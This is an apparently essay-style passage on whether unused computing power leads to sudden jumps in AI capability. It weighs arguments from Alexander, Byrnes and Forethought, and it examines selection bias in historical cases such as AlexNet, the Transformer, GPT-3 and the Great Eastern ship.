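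On the other hand, the obstacles that held back AlexNet and GPT-3 are much smaller now. Leading companies have the clusters, the engineers and the belief that scaling works. They can also choose to train a model with less compute than they have available. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with under 10^26 FLOP, less than a fifth of what Grok 4 had used a year earlier. METR's finding that OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times as fast in early 2026 may show how quickly a company can catch up once its machines are in place.

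Alexander expects companies to stay with language models for as long as these keep improving. If progress stops, he expects them to spend a few months trying alternatives they already know about, and then continue from where they left off at about the same rate, without a jump in performance. This requires the new method to start roughly where the old one stopped. If it performs much better with the same compute, its first full-sized model would be a jump even if the companies switched in an orderly way.

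Steven Byrnes expects this. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that a different kind of AI, one that learns more like the brain does, could reach human level after training on about one gaming GPU. Going from a version that looks irrelevant to one far beyond humans might take up to 30 person-years of work. If he is right, the slack would be many thousandfold rather than 69-fold, since single companies own hundreds of thousands of chips.

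Byrnes concedes that very profitable inventions rarely come many years after they become possible. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. His main evidence is the human brain, which shows that a powerful learning method exists that nobody has yet worked out. But the brain isn't evidence that the method would run on one gaming GPU, and none of the three breakthroughs in this history came close to that large a reduction in compute. Even for AlexNet, seven years of better methods cut the compute needed to match its result by a factor of only 44.

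Forethought considers the separate question of how fast methods would improve if compute stopped growing. Using figures from Gundlach and colleagues, it reports that better methods raised efficiency 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, while compute was growing. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and most of that slower progress would still have come from the Transformer.

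If a method's advantage grows with scale, finding it late makes the jump larger. In Forethought's example, a method that would save a factor of 3 today might save a factor of 100 later, when people use it with more compute. The curves for the LSTM and the Transformer give a rough estimate of this effect. The compute an LSTM needs, relative to a Transformer, grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.39. If everybody had continued with LSTMs for three more years while compute budgets grew 69-fold, the Transformer's advantage on arrival would have been about five times larger (69^0.39).

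But a growing advantage also makes the method easier to find. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. A good Transformer would beat an LSTM by perhaps a factor of 1,000, and even a badly built one by perhaps 100, so researchers could hardly miss it. Long delays should therefore be rare for such methods, as long as compute keeps growing and somebody tries them. The fast-weight networks of 1991 give some reason to doubt that somebody will.

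Forethought finds that the argument supports opposing predictions about progress with fixed compute. Past progress would have been slower without growth in compute, which suggests that progress would slow if that growth stopped. But the methods that become useful at 10^27 or 10^32 FLOP may be more numerous or more powerful than those found so far, and nobody can check this beforehand. Limiting the size of training runs would probably hold back progress more than people used to think. Trying to slow the discovery of methods while compute keeps growing would probably achieve less.

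### Hindsight and selection

AlexNet, neural translation and GPT-3 are a biased sample for estimating how often unused computing power leads to a jump, because all three worked and are famous for arriving suddenly. AI Impacts acknowledges the same bias in its own study, which mostly covered technologies that somebody had suggested as likely examples. It found a clear jump of more than a century of progress in 12 of 38 trends. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that only about 4 of 50 technologies would show such a jump, and that even this may be too high.

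The sample should also include failures, because being able to build something at a much larger scale doesn't guarantee that it is worth building. In the 1850s the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel used available materials and money to build the Great Eastern, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it. Its cargo holds were apparently never full, it lost money for years, and about four decades passed before anyone built a larger ship. If it had been very profitable, people might now say that other shipbuilders had lacked the nerve to build one.

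Ideas that came too early are harder to classify. In 2022, Gwern reread old papers and found some that had the right idea, such as training one model on several kinds of data, but lacked the data and compute to make it work. Small refinements of ordinary image networks had overtaken them. Readers at the time could not easily have told these papers from ones whose ideas never worked at any scale, and a sceptic who rejected both kinds would have been right most of the time.

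Hindsight also makes the successes look more predictable than they were. Gwern notes that nobody expected diffusion models, the method behind many image generators, to take over from 2020. Gwern had not seen anyone try to explain afterwards why people should have expected it. In 2022, Gwern predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, but the release of ChatGPT proved this wrong within months.

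Forecasts written down beforehand avoid much of this bias, so Jones's post is useful evidence despite its error. We can test Alexander's claim in a similar way. If another method as important as the Transformer appears, we can count the months from its first publication to the first training run that uses it at the scale of the largest existing models. The Transformer took about 35 months, from June 2017 to GPT-3. If Alexander is right, the next such method should take much less time.
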